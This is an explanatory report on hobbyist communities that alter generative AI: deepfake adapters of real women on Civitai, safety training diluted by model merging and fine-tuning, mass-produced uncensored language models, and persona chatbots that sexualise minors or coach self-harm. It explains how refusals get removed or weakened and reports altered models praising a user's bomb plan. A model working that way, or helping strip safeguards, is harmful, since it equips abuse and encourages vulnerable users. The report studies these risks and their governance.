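Civitai opened in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion's release, and had about 3 million registered users two years later. Members upload models with sample pictures, a description and tags. Others download the models, like them and post what they make with them, often with a record of the models they used.

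*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) analysed data on 40.6 million images and 231,252 models from the site's first two years. Adapters made up 96% of the models. The rest were checkpoints, the full models that adapters need to work.

Much of this is ordinary fan culture. About 30% of the models were tagged "anime", and the busiest cluster of tags concerned characters from series such as *Dragon Ball*, *One Piece* and *Gundam*. Other adapters imitate painting styles or help with clothing and scenery. Wagner and Cetinic acknowledge that adapters gave artists and researchers new creative possibilities. About 85% of the adapters did not carry Civitai's flag for real people, though many of those were sexual.

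The site's rewards influenced what members made. Wagner and Cetinic suspect that creators added popular tags such as "female" and "sexy" to get attention, even for adapters that only changed the visual style. This is plausible, but Civitai does not disclose how tags affect what visitors see. Members could also tip one another in Buzz, a virtual currency that costs about a dollar per thousand. Tips for models of celebrities totaled only about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model, so they were probably not why people made these models.

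### Adapters of real people

The best-known count comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which searched Civitai for models tagged "Celebrity". Nearly all of them made deepfakes, which are realistic pictures of identifiable people. The search found 34,439 such models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022.

The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, all based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open-weight image model. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict a real person, and that 96% of those depicted a woman. That percentage doesn't cover the larger group of 35,000, but the larger group looks much the same, as 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted individual women.

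Most of the women in that top hundred were actors or musicians, but less famous people appeared further down the list. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models carried an Instagram tag, and one woman had fewer than 10,000 followers there. A creator needs only a few photographs and a consumer-grade computer, so almost anyone with pictures online could become a subject.

A few members uploaded far more models than the rest. One account uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders contributed only one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning prolific uploaders could slow the supply. This would help somewhat, but closing the busiest account would have removed only about 3% of the models.

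The download figures measure interest and availability better than they measure harm. Downloads average about 430 per model, and the top hundred models account for roughly a tenth of the total. A collector who downloads 500 adapters and never opens them adds 500 to the count, while someone who downloads one and makes 10,000 pictures with it adds one. The figures do not show how many of the pictures were sexual or whether anyone else saw them, and they exclude files shared privately.

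Wagner and Cetinic give a closer estimate of the number of people affected. They found 33,804 adapters with Civitai's flag for real people and, after merging those that depicted the same person, counted 16,078 individuals. The total is approximate because they used software to extract the names, and some creators had disguised names by replacing letters with numbers.

Tags are weak evidence of what the creators intended. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but creators had reason to be discreet because Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people. It allowed models that could produce such pictures, as long as the sample pictures were decent. One creator mentioned in a model's description that they had trained it on sexual pictures. Some people probably wanted an adapter for parody or fan art, but Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the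 subject's consent in any model card they examined.

### Imageboard habits in the training tools

The community also changed the tools in a way that affected users who didn't want to make pornography. Training an adapter requires a caption for every picture, and most people use a program to write the captions because doing it by hand is slow. Several popular captioning programs were trained on tags from Danbooru, an anime website where users label pictures with short tags such as "1girl, red dress, white background". Danbooru has many tags for sexual content and comparatively few for nature or art history.

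Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning method for about 11,000 of Civitai's most downloaded models. More than 70% of the adapters in this sample had captions in the style of Danbooru, an anime site. Only 14% had captions that matched the main alternative, a program that writes whole sentences and has no explicit sexual terms in its vocabulary. Among adapters of real people, 42.6% included Danbooru tags, so their creators were using anime labels to describe photographs of real women.

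About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's sexual category, and 5.6% had a term for sexualised drawings of children. Captions show how people labelled the training pictures, not what users later made. Wagner and Cetinic point out that a drawing protected as artistic expression may become illegal when a model renders it as a photograph. A similar mistake occurred in the "night nurse" example, where instructions that were correct in one country became dangerous in another. The volunteers who tagged the drawings, the programmer who chose a convenient captioning tool and the hobbyist who kept the default setting may all have meant no harm.

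The pair also prompted the ten most popular full models with the single word "woman" or "man". The models mostly drew women naked and often drew men in professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models had a similar but weaker bias. Some of the ten specialised in adult content, so the test shows what popular models do but cannot isolate the effect of the captions.

Civitai's content as a whole grew more adult over the same period. The share of images rated above the mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These figures include images with only revealing clothes or some violence, so they overstate the amount of pornography.

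### Paid requests

In late 2023, Civitai introduced "bounties", which let members offer Buzz for a model or picture they wanted. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the first requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all women. At least one was for a private person with no significant online presence.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Six in ten were for an adapter, which others could reuse, and not just a picture. Adult material made up 48% of the requests, and fictional characters were the next largest group at 30%. The researchers used a language model to find requests for depictions of real people, then checked its choices by hand. They confirmed 323 such requests, about 7% of the total,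 of which 290 were for depictions of women.

Only 24 of the 323 openly asked for adult material. The true number is probably higher, partly because the language model refused to process very explicit example pictures, so the researchers could search only titles and descriptions. Buyers can also use an adapter ordered with non-explicit examples to make explicit pictures later. But the study did not follow what buyers did with the results, so the other 299 cannot be assumed to be disguised requests for pornography.

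Users hardly ever discussed consent. In three cases the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, other members questioned the ethics of a request, and the requester replied that the pictures showed his wife. Nobody could verify this, and Civitai gave the woman no way to confirm it.

Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for real people, stating that only work-safe images were allowed and how the person depicted could ask for removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86% of the work-safe requests but only 58% of the adult ones, which were already against the rules.

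Bounties brought in people who lacked the skill to make an adapter and had no friend who would make one for them. The Reddit user who posted the sari picture had depended on a stranger's favour, but a Civitai member could offer a reward.

### What filtering the training data changed

In November 2022, Stability AI tried a stronger control by removing adult pictures from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users who wanted such images first had to teach the model to make them. Kamachee and colleagues later found 37,075 adult-content models on Civitai based on version 1 and only 186 based on version 2.

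Much of that gap reflects version 2's general unpopularity. Version 1 had 0.49 adult models for every ordinary one and version 2 had 0.20. Given the overall gap, these ratios imply that version 1 also had about 80 times as many ordinary models as version 2. Filtering seems to have cut the adult share of models by about half, from 33% to 17%, but most users stayed with version 1 for everything. Some Reddit users said they disliked version 2 because it was poor at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. Filtering would probably have achieved more if it had been applied to the first release, because Stability AI could not recall version 1 once it was out.

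Open-weight video models now raise the same problem. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular model families and found that none of the developers reported testing what their model could do after harmful fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning produces most specialised versions.

### Payment firms, new laws and the files that moved

Civitai tightened its rules in 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped members earning money from real people's likenesses and made that material harder to find. In May it banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. A rival site, Tensor.Art, announced what it called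 temporary limits on pornography and celebrity models, which 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* also attributed to payment companies.

This pressure works on a site that sells its own currency but has less effect on volunteers who give files away. Members of the deepfake community organised an archive and had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face by July 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that the company's executives had called for an end to such pornography a year earlier.

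The 5,000 re-uploaded models are about a seventh of those Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban may have made most of the models harder to find. Ghosh and colleagues still saw deepfakes on Civitai in early 2026. Some users also stopped relying on public sites. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes people learning to make images in private as the legal risks of sharing them grew.

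Kamachee and colleagues argue that removal can still help after copies exist. They cite research on pirated films and music in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the pirated files. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may give up if a tool takes an evening to find. The most committed people built the archive, so it doesn't show that others would keep looking.

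By 2026, people could undress someone in a photograph without an adapter. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model on the company's computers. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine leading image-editing models on the site by giving each an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her. Seven complied. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all monitored requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the output.

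Hugging Face has a host's usual control over its Spaces. In August 2026, AI Forensics reported that its prototype could automatically find Spaces capable of making such images. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) had already asked Hugging Face, in a letter of 30 July, how it reviewed these tools before they became public.

Most of the new laws cover images or finished apps rather than adapters. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026). England and Wales made sharing them a crime, and in May 2025 the British government was also planning to criminalise making them, according to Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). By July 2026, the European Union was close to banning "nudify" apps, but Stan observed in *Hugging Face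 hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) that the tools behind them were hosted on Hugging Face. Even if a platform deletes every image made with an adapter, other people can still use the adapter to make more.

### What the developers had listed

The harm was documented before Stable Diffusion's public release. The model card listed impersonation as a misuse, journalists warned about fake images of public figures, and OpenAI had already built filters against celebrity names and sexual content. The card deserves only partial credit, because it listed impersonation and sexual content separately and, for sexual content, mentioned the consent of viewers rather than the people depicted.

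Stability AI expected a community to form, invited people to join it, and presented it as a benefit. There was also evidence of a harmful community. Online groups had been developing tools for fake pornography for years, and 4chan users were already misusing the leaked model. The model card could have listed this community but did not.

Stable Diffusion's model card covered what a person might do with the model, such as impersonating someone or sharing violent images. It did not cover someone altering the model to do one of these things well and giving the result to thousands of strangers. The licence came closer to addressing this because it had to accompany every copy, but it relied on people obeying it.

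In August 2022, someone could have written a broad entry predicting that users would train the model to depict particular people and share the results. Nobody could have named Civitai then, and people had yet to apply LoRA, a technique for language models, to image generators. Even so, the broad entry would have pointed to removing adult pictures from the training data, a control that Stability AI adopted three months later.

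## Modified and merged copies of open-weight language models

Language-model hobbyists got a shared model to build on six months after image-generation hobbyists did. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models offered to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, and anyone could get a copy. People have since published many thousands of altered open-weight language models. Many of the changes add a skill, a language or a writing style. Others weaken the model's refusals, on purpose or by accident.

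### The LLaMA leak

Models descended from the same LLaMA model arrange their parameters in the same way, so hobbyists can combine the changes they make to their copies. The leaked LLaMA models had no refusals to remove, because Meta had trained them only to continue a text. Meta's next family, Llama 2, which the public could download from July 2023, included chat versions that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests.

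Meta's researchers ran standard tests on LLaMA for bias, toxic language and false answers, and cautioned in their paper that such tests do not capture all the risks. They tested the models only as Meta had trained them and did not examine what the models might write after other people trained them further. Meta vetted applicants for access because it expected some misuse. It could have expected a leak too, since Stable Diffusion had leaked the previous August.

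### How merging dilutes safety training

A common way to merge several models into one uses the formula

θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

Here θ₀ is the parameters of the base model, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the parameters of the models being merged, all of which derive from it. Each bracket is the change made by one model's training. The person merging the models chooses the weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which set how much of each change to keep.

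Suppose that a single parameter governs refusals, and that a model refuses a dangerous request whenever this parameter is above 2. It is 0 in the base model and 3 in a chat model with safety training. It is still 0 in a storytelling model and a coding model, because their training had nothing to do with refusals. A hobbyist who wants a chatbot that can also write stories and code gives each of the three a weight of one third. The merged value is

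0 + ⅓(3 − 0) + ⅓(0 − 0) + ⅓(0 − 0) = 1,

which is below 2, so the merged model answers the dangerous request. Nobody tried to remove the safety training, but the merge kept only a third of it. The hobbyist will probably test the new model on stories and code, and may never ask it anything dangerous.

The merged model would have kept the refusals if each model had a weight of 1, because the parameter would stay at 3. It would also stay at 3 if all the models descended from a base that already refuses and their later training didn't change the parameter. Real models spread refusals over many parameters, and the changes interfere with one another, so this arithmetic shows how dilution can happen but not how large it will be.

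*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests the simplest kind of merge, mixing a safety-trained model with its own base model in varying proportions. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the base model's share grew, until they settled near the base model's own level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, so mixing weakened the effect of the safety training without adding such knowledge.

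The researchers argue that such a merge adds no risk, because the base model is already public and the merge is at least as safe. That is a fair point about someone looking for a model that won't refuse, but it is less reassuring for a school that picks a merged chatbot because one of the models it derives from had a reputation for caution.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairwise merges of five specialised versions of Llama 2. Without a jailbreak, the merged models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. All five versions had inherited safety training from their base model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a mixture of two models often does better than either one on tests of what people prefer.

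The outcome of a merge depends on which models went into it, and people who download a merged model often cannot find that out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) analysed 500 model cards on Hugging Face and found gaps in their information about a model's ancestry, safety training and observed behaviour.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does

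Safeguards can also weaken when someone fine-tunes a single model for an innocent purpose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared 12 public descendants of two small models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, with the safety-trained originals. The 15 public tests covered harmful requests, help with hacking, needless refusals and general ability.

The results varied widely. The table gives the change from the original for six of the models, in percentage points. A minus sign means the fine-tuned model did worse.

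| Fine-tuned model | Original | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder, for programming | Qwen3 | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC, for calling other programs | Qwen3 | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| code-instruct, for programming | Llama 3.2 | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Instruct-v2-FC, for calling other programs | Llama 3.2 | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct, a general assistant | Llama 3.2 | +6.2 | −0.5 |
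| A model with its refusals deliberately weakened | Llama 3.2 | −1.9 | −2.0 |

One of the programming models lost more than 13 points on safety, although its purpose was unrelated to harmful requests. A model for calling other programs became much safer but refused far more harmless requests. The deliberately altered model lost fewer points than either programming model, so a model's label is a poor guide to its behaviour. Han and Takahashi conclude that the damage is systematic but not a uniform collapse of safety.

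The eight Llama descendants lost an average of 4.9 points on safety, but the researchers counted the raw model from before safety training as one of the eight. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The researchers also chose models with good documentation and included some that people had made unsafe on purpose, so the study cannot show what share of all public fine-tunes have lost their safeguards.

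The safety lost in fine-tuning can be partly restored. Han and Takahashi made an adapter from each safety-trained original and added it to that model's descendants. On the Llama models, this raised average safety by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. On the Qwen models, gains in safety more often came with losses in general ability or willingness to answer harmless questions.

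### Deliberate uncensoring

People who uncensor a model on purpose usually say so in its name or description, because that is how users find it, but a model that loses its safeguards by accident has no such label. The two cases also call for different controls. A hobbyist who has weakened a model's safeguards by mistake might welcome an automatic test at upload that reports the problem, whereas someone who did it on purpose would take the same result as proof of success.

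Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested how well deliberately removing a model's safeguards works. He collected records of 8,608 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) on Hugging Face, picked 20 modified models and gave them unsafe requests on topics such as election disinformation and crime. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and modified ones with 80.0%. Size made little difference, as some versions with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion.

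The 20 models are about 0.2% of the repositories, so the 80% figure describes well-chosen examples better than the whole collection. The figure also changed during publication. 10a Labs, a company that studies the misuse of AI, quotes 74.1% from the preprint. In January 2026 the journal published a two-page notice on Sokhansanj's article, which is worth checking for anyone who relies on the exact figures. Even a fairly large correction would not eliminate the 60-point gap between modified and unmodified models.

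### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the fullest account of how these models spread. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies.

Repackaging mostly means compression. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits it takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop, though the model loses some quality. Volunteers compress all kinds of models, which helps people who cannot afford specialised hardware.

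10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, who modify models to remove refusals, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who repackage the results. Only about a quarter of the producers also redistribute. The company saw no sign of explicit coordination between them. A producer publishes a model and a redistributor repackages it, often because a user has asked for it.

Most producers of uncensored models (61%) have published only one. Redistribution is much more concentrated than production, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. The busiest account made 2,905 copies (36%) and runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions. The owner of another of the three describes himself as part of the same team. For him, uncensored models are a sideline in a conversion service that has handled more than 26,000 models.

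Uncensoring a model used to take some knowledge of how models work. In November 2025, a free tool reduced the job to a single command. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About half of the people who used the tool made only one model, compared with around 70% of those who used fine-tuning.

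The tool probably does not explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the period, about 155 originals a month came from other or unidentified methods, which is still well above 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the tool, because many model descriptions omit the method.

The company also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that use these models and found 1,643. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. General chatbots were the largest category at 37%, and 16% were for processing documents. Together the programs had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, an average of roughly seven each,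 so many probably had few users.

New programs began to multiply in mid-2025, several months before the one-command tool appeared. 10a Labs links this growth to a separate service that made compressed models easy to install. One family of uncensored models, available by default on that service, powered 30% of the programs. Ease of use seems to have mattered more to programmers than producers' output.

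### What deleting one repository achieves

One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies on other people's accounts, or roughly nine each. If Hugging Face deleted one original, an average of about nine copies would remain. Closing the producer's whole account would remove just under 10% of the repositories that hold these models.

Users still lose something when the original is deleted, because it is the only one of the ten versions at full quality. Sokhansanj found that uncompressed models were the most downloaded, and people who want to train or merge the model further also prefer the full-quality version. Deleting the original before anyone has compressed it achieves far more, because it may prevent all nine compressed copies.

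Closing the three busiest redistributors would do more than closing any producer. If their 52% share applied to this producer's models, removing their copies along with the source would leave about four copies of each model. For a model with the average of 2.4 copies, about one would remain. But these accounts also convert many ordinary models, so closing them would deprive other users of a useful service. The second-busiest account, with 936 copies, has already disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that copies of its files still exist elsewhere.

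All the copies in this count were on Hugging Face, so the company could in principle delete all ten versions at once, but it would first have to recognise them. Names help, but uploaders can change them. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, tracing the models' ancestry from their parameters alone would take millions of comparisons across the site. Hugging Face also cannot delete copies hosted elsewhere. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found that 33% of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

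### How reliable the counts are

Published counts of uncensored models differ because researchers counted different things. In May 2026, NPR reported that over 6,000 models had been altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Michigan Public carried the story as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Original uncensored models |
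| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and harmful training datasets |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some base models that never had any |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Repositories that match keywords such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" |
| Michigan Public | over 6,000 | Models altered by one technique |

Keyword searches produce both false positives and false negatives. "Roleplay" matches models for interactive fiction that may still refuse dangerous requests, while a model that lost its safeguards in a careless merge will not match any of the keywords. Lin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by tracing which models and datasets each model came from. They tested a random sample of 84 of the models they found, and all were uncensored. But their definition is broad enough to include models that nobody modified to remove safeguards.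 The most downloaded model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is a base model from the French company Mistral.

10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results. The model rejected 30% of them as irrelevant, and the company did not have people check a sample of its decisions. Such errors do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose that one in ten of the programs GPT-5 labelled malicious were not, and that one in ten of the ambiguous ones were. The true total would be 370 + 123 = 493, or 30% of the programs instead of 25%. The search also left out private repositories and Chinese hosting sites. The broad findings, that copies outnumber originals and that output has risen, are much more reliable than the exact percentages.

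### Why people use them

Privacy is one attraction of running a model on a personal computer. The model works without the internet, so no company can read the questions. This matters to a person with an embarrassing illness as much as to a criminal. Because the questions are private, nobody knows how common each kind of use is, and the evidence about motives is largely anecdotal.

Others are tired of needless refusals. A chatbot may treat a crime novelist's request for a convincing poisoner as a threat, for example. Uncensored models are also popular for sexual fiction and role-play. Researchers use them to study attacks, and NPR's sources said the models can help security specialists and let police simulate a terrorist plot. The developer of one uncensoring tool objects on principle to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and told NPR that an AI model is a tool for finding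 information, like a search engine.

Some people want uncensored models to help them commit crimes. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, where experienced members also gave newcomers detailed instructions for building cheap substitutes for commercially sold crime chatbots. NPR reported that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. None of the studies counts victims or establishes how much the models helped.

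Unlike a search engine, an altered model can also encourage a user who is planning violence. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that this encouragement worries him most. In demonstrations, some altered models responded cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb and praised the idea. An isolated person might take that praise seriously.

### Whether developers test altered copies

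Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff simulated a skilled attacker with a large budget, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). They trained the larger of the two models to comply with unsafe requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking, where they thought an attacker had a plausible chance of making it dangerous. The altered versions did not reach "High", the capability level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards.

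Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent. This is a serious test, more demanding than most hobbyists could run.

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open-weight models much more dangerous than they already were. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it might slightly increase the biology capabilities of such models but would not substantially advance them. Two strong Chinese models came out during the tests, and OpenAI added them to the comparison, which made gpt-oss look less exceptional. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer makes it, ten releases that each raise a score by 2% will raise it by 22% in total without any one of them counting as a substantial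 advance.

Few other developers have reported such tests. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released by October 2025, and only the one for gpt-oss mentioned testing altered copies. They note that other developers may have run tests without reporting them. Their survey predates newer models, such as the one in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) and Ergo, which Amazon (2026) says customers can adapt with their own data. Researchers increasingly expect these tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats studying malicious fine-tuning as necessary for any worst-case assessment.

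Testing can inform the decision to release a model, but it does not make the model harder to alter. Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge after training, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that others can undo this with fewer than 100 examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. The Singapore Consensus cites a study in which this made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning about biological hazards as the usual later-stage methods did.

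Filtering a model's training data seems to limit its knowledge of whole fields of science but not to control general behaviors such as refusing harmful requests, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can therefore use filtering to limit what an uncensored copy can reveal about pathogens, but not to stop it from writing a fraudulent email. A user can still supply the missing information by putting a textbook in the prompt.

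### What was listed beforehand

Meta's LLaMA paper listed toxic, biased and false text as harms, but not the use of copies altered by other people to help commit crimes. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card included this harm, at least for weapons and hacking. It covered lesser crimes such as fraud in less depth, although altered copies can help with those too.

Some of the people likely to modify gpt-oss had already been identified when it came out. OpenAI planned for determined attackers with expertise and money, but not for a volunteer who compresses whatever models people request, or a hobbyist who merges a model that has strong safeguards with two that have weak ones. Both had been working in public for at least a year and a half, and neither needs to intend harm. For LLaMA, Meta had considered that individual applicants might misuse the model, but not that a community would share it.

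OpenAI had also listed part of the route, the fine-tuning of weights that it could not recall. It left out the copying that keeps an altered model available after its maker's account is gone, and the accidental loss of safeguards through merging, though it could have included both in August 2025. Including the copying would have shown a use for agreements with hosts about how quickly to act on a reported model. Including the accidental loss would have shown a use for a free test that hobbyists could run before publishing, to check a model's refusals.

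## Builders of harmful character chatbots

On sites such as Character.AI, Chub AI and JanitorAI, a user can write a persona in a few minutes, without retraining a model, and publish it for strangers to chat with. Users write most of the characters on these sites. Many are romantic leads or figures from games and anime. Others sexualize children or encourage people to starve or injure themselves, and some of those come from online groups that existed before the chatbots.

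### How users write and publish a persona

To make a character on Character.AI, a creator enters a name and a greeting, and can add a tagline, a description and a longer definition of how the character behaves. When someone opens a chat, the site feeds this text to its language model along with the conversation so far, and the model writes the character's next line. For example, a creator might enter the name "Lighthouse keeper", the greeting "Mind the wet steps" and a sentence about disliking visitors. The model will then improvise the part of a grumpy old man throughout the chat. New characters are public unless the creator chooses otherwise.

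Chub AI hosts "character cards", files containing the same sort of text. Users can connect a card to a hosted model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or load it into a program on their own computer that runs an open-weight model. Character.AI runs both its site and its model, so it can remove a character or change how the model plays it. Control over Chub AI's characters is more divided, because Chub AI can delete a card but not the copies people have saved, and a model's developer can refuse a request but cannot delete the card.

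### How Graphika counted harmful characters

Graphika's *Character Flaws*, published in March 2025, covers the three sites above, SpicyChat and CrushOn.AI. The analysts searched each site for terms linked to three kinds of harmful character and counted those active on 31 January 2025. To study the people who made them, they collected the most popular posts from eight Reddit communities over six months. They also read 4chan archives and public Discord servers.

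The analysts found more than 10,000 characters presented as sexualised minors. Nearly all were on Chub AI, where 7,140 carried one kind of label and about 4,000 carried another. The other four sites together had just over 100. They relied on labels and did not chat with these characters, so they will have missed any whose creators avoided the obvious words.

The number of characters is also a poor guide to how much people use them. The Chub AI cards that Graphika cites as examples had between 20,000 and 109,000 chats each, while a single character on JanitorAI had 4.5 million. So a site with few such characters may still have a large audience for them.

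Extremist characters, such as mass shooters and racist stereotypes, were much rarer than the other harmful types. No site had more than 50, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of user-made characters. Graphika thinks individuals working alone made most of those with no sexual purpose, whereas communities helped people make the other harmful types. That may help explain why the search found so few.

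### Older groups and a new hobby

People with eating disorders and people who self-harm had formed large networks on X and Tumblr long before language models became popular. Some members look for company while they harm themselves, or for someone strict to stop them eating. The networks already had their own slang and a shared idea of what such a companion should say. But a member who took on the role might fall asleep, recover, or become frightened and call for help.

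Hobbyists who write chatbot personas had tools for making characters that could act as a coach or companion at any hour, and some sites required no technical skill. Members of online eating disorder and self-harm groups added specialised knowledge that the hobbyists lacked, producing "anorexia coaches" that berate the user and "self-harm buddies" that claim to self-harm too. Some of these characters could use the groups' slang without further prompting. Technically able members explained on social media how to make and use them. Three of Graphika's examples on Character.AI had more than 3,000, 5,000 and 15,000 chats.

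Fans of true crime similarly built chatbots of serial killers and mass shooters, mostly for romantic or sexual role-play. Builders of sexual characters, by contrast, formed communities around the technology itself. They trade jailbreaks, as the forums described earlier do, and 4chan users have held weekly character-writing contests since 2021. Some of the 2024 contests had themes that led entrants to sexualise minors.

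Support from a chatbot can be harmful when it encourages a user's illness. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, warned in CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* that supportive characters can amplify a person's most destructive urges. She considers teenagers especially vulnerable, partly because malnourishment affects their developing brains. This is a clinician's judgement, and Graphika did not measure what happened to users. Measuring the effects would be difficult because people who are already ill seek out these characters, so a high rate of illness among users would not show that the characters had caused it.

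Graphika's analysts also easily got similar coaching from general-purpose chatbots made by leading developers. Closing the persona sites would therefore make ready-made coaches harder to find, but a determined user could still create one.

The communities set some limits of their own. Reddit members broadly agreed that under-18s should not use sites with explicit content, and some considered sexualised child characters unacceptable. Contributors to 4chan's technology board showed little concern. Many creators label disturbing characters with a warning tag borrowed from fan fiction, which helps people avoid such material but also helps others find it. Members generally corrected newcomers who thought a character was conscious, whereas some of the groups in a later section spread that belief.

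Daniel Siegel, one of Graphika's authors, told CyberScoop that many of the companies are small start-ups still working out how to handle abuse. He thought they more likely lacked resources and experience than acted out of malice. That explanation is fair for a site's first months, but less fair once journalists and researchers have reported particular characters to the site.

### What most people build

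In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied the characters that Character.AI users in general make. They collected 5.76 million character descriptions by about 338,000 creators, an average of about 17 each. They then analysed 1,468 of the most popular characters and a random sample of 1,000, all in English.

| Feature of the description | Popular characters | Random sample |
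|---|---|---|
| Romantic or otherwise intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Character from an existing game, series or other fandom | 39% | 57% |
| Unequal power between character and user | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |

A character can have several of these features. Violence and obsession were about twice as common among the popular characters as in the random sample, but the researchers found the language not very graphic. Much of it resembles popular romantic fiction, such as a story about a possessive mafia boss. The percentages describe what creators wrote, and the chats that follow may differ.

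Creators gave an age for 23% of the popular characters, and about a fifth of those descriptions included someone aged 13 to 17. That is about 5% of all popular characters. The researchers found some descriptions that paired a minor with an adult, but a teenage character in a school story, for example, is not in itself a sign of abuse.

The researchers also read 2,078 Reddit posts, in which users described clear benefits. Some used characters to get past writer's block or finish a story. One person rehearsed situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, and called this an important part of recovery. Others felt unable to stop. A user who averaged almost seven hours a day had hoped it would cure their loneliness, but became lonelier. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much.

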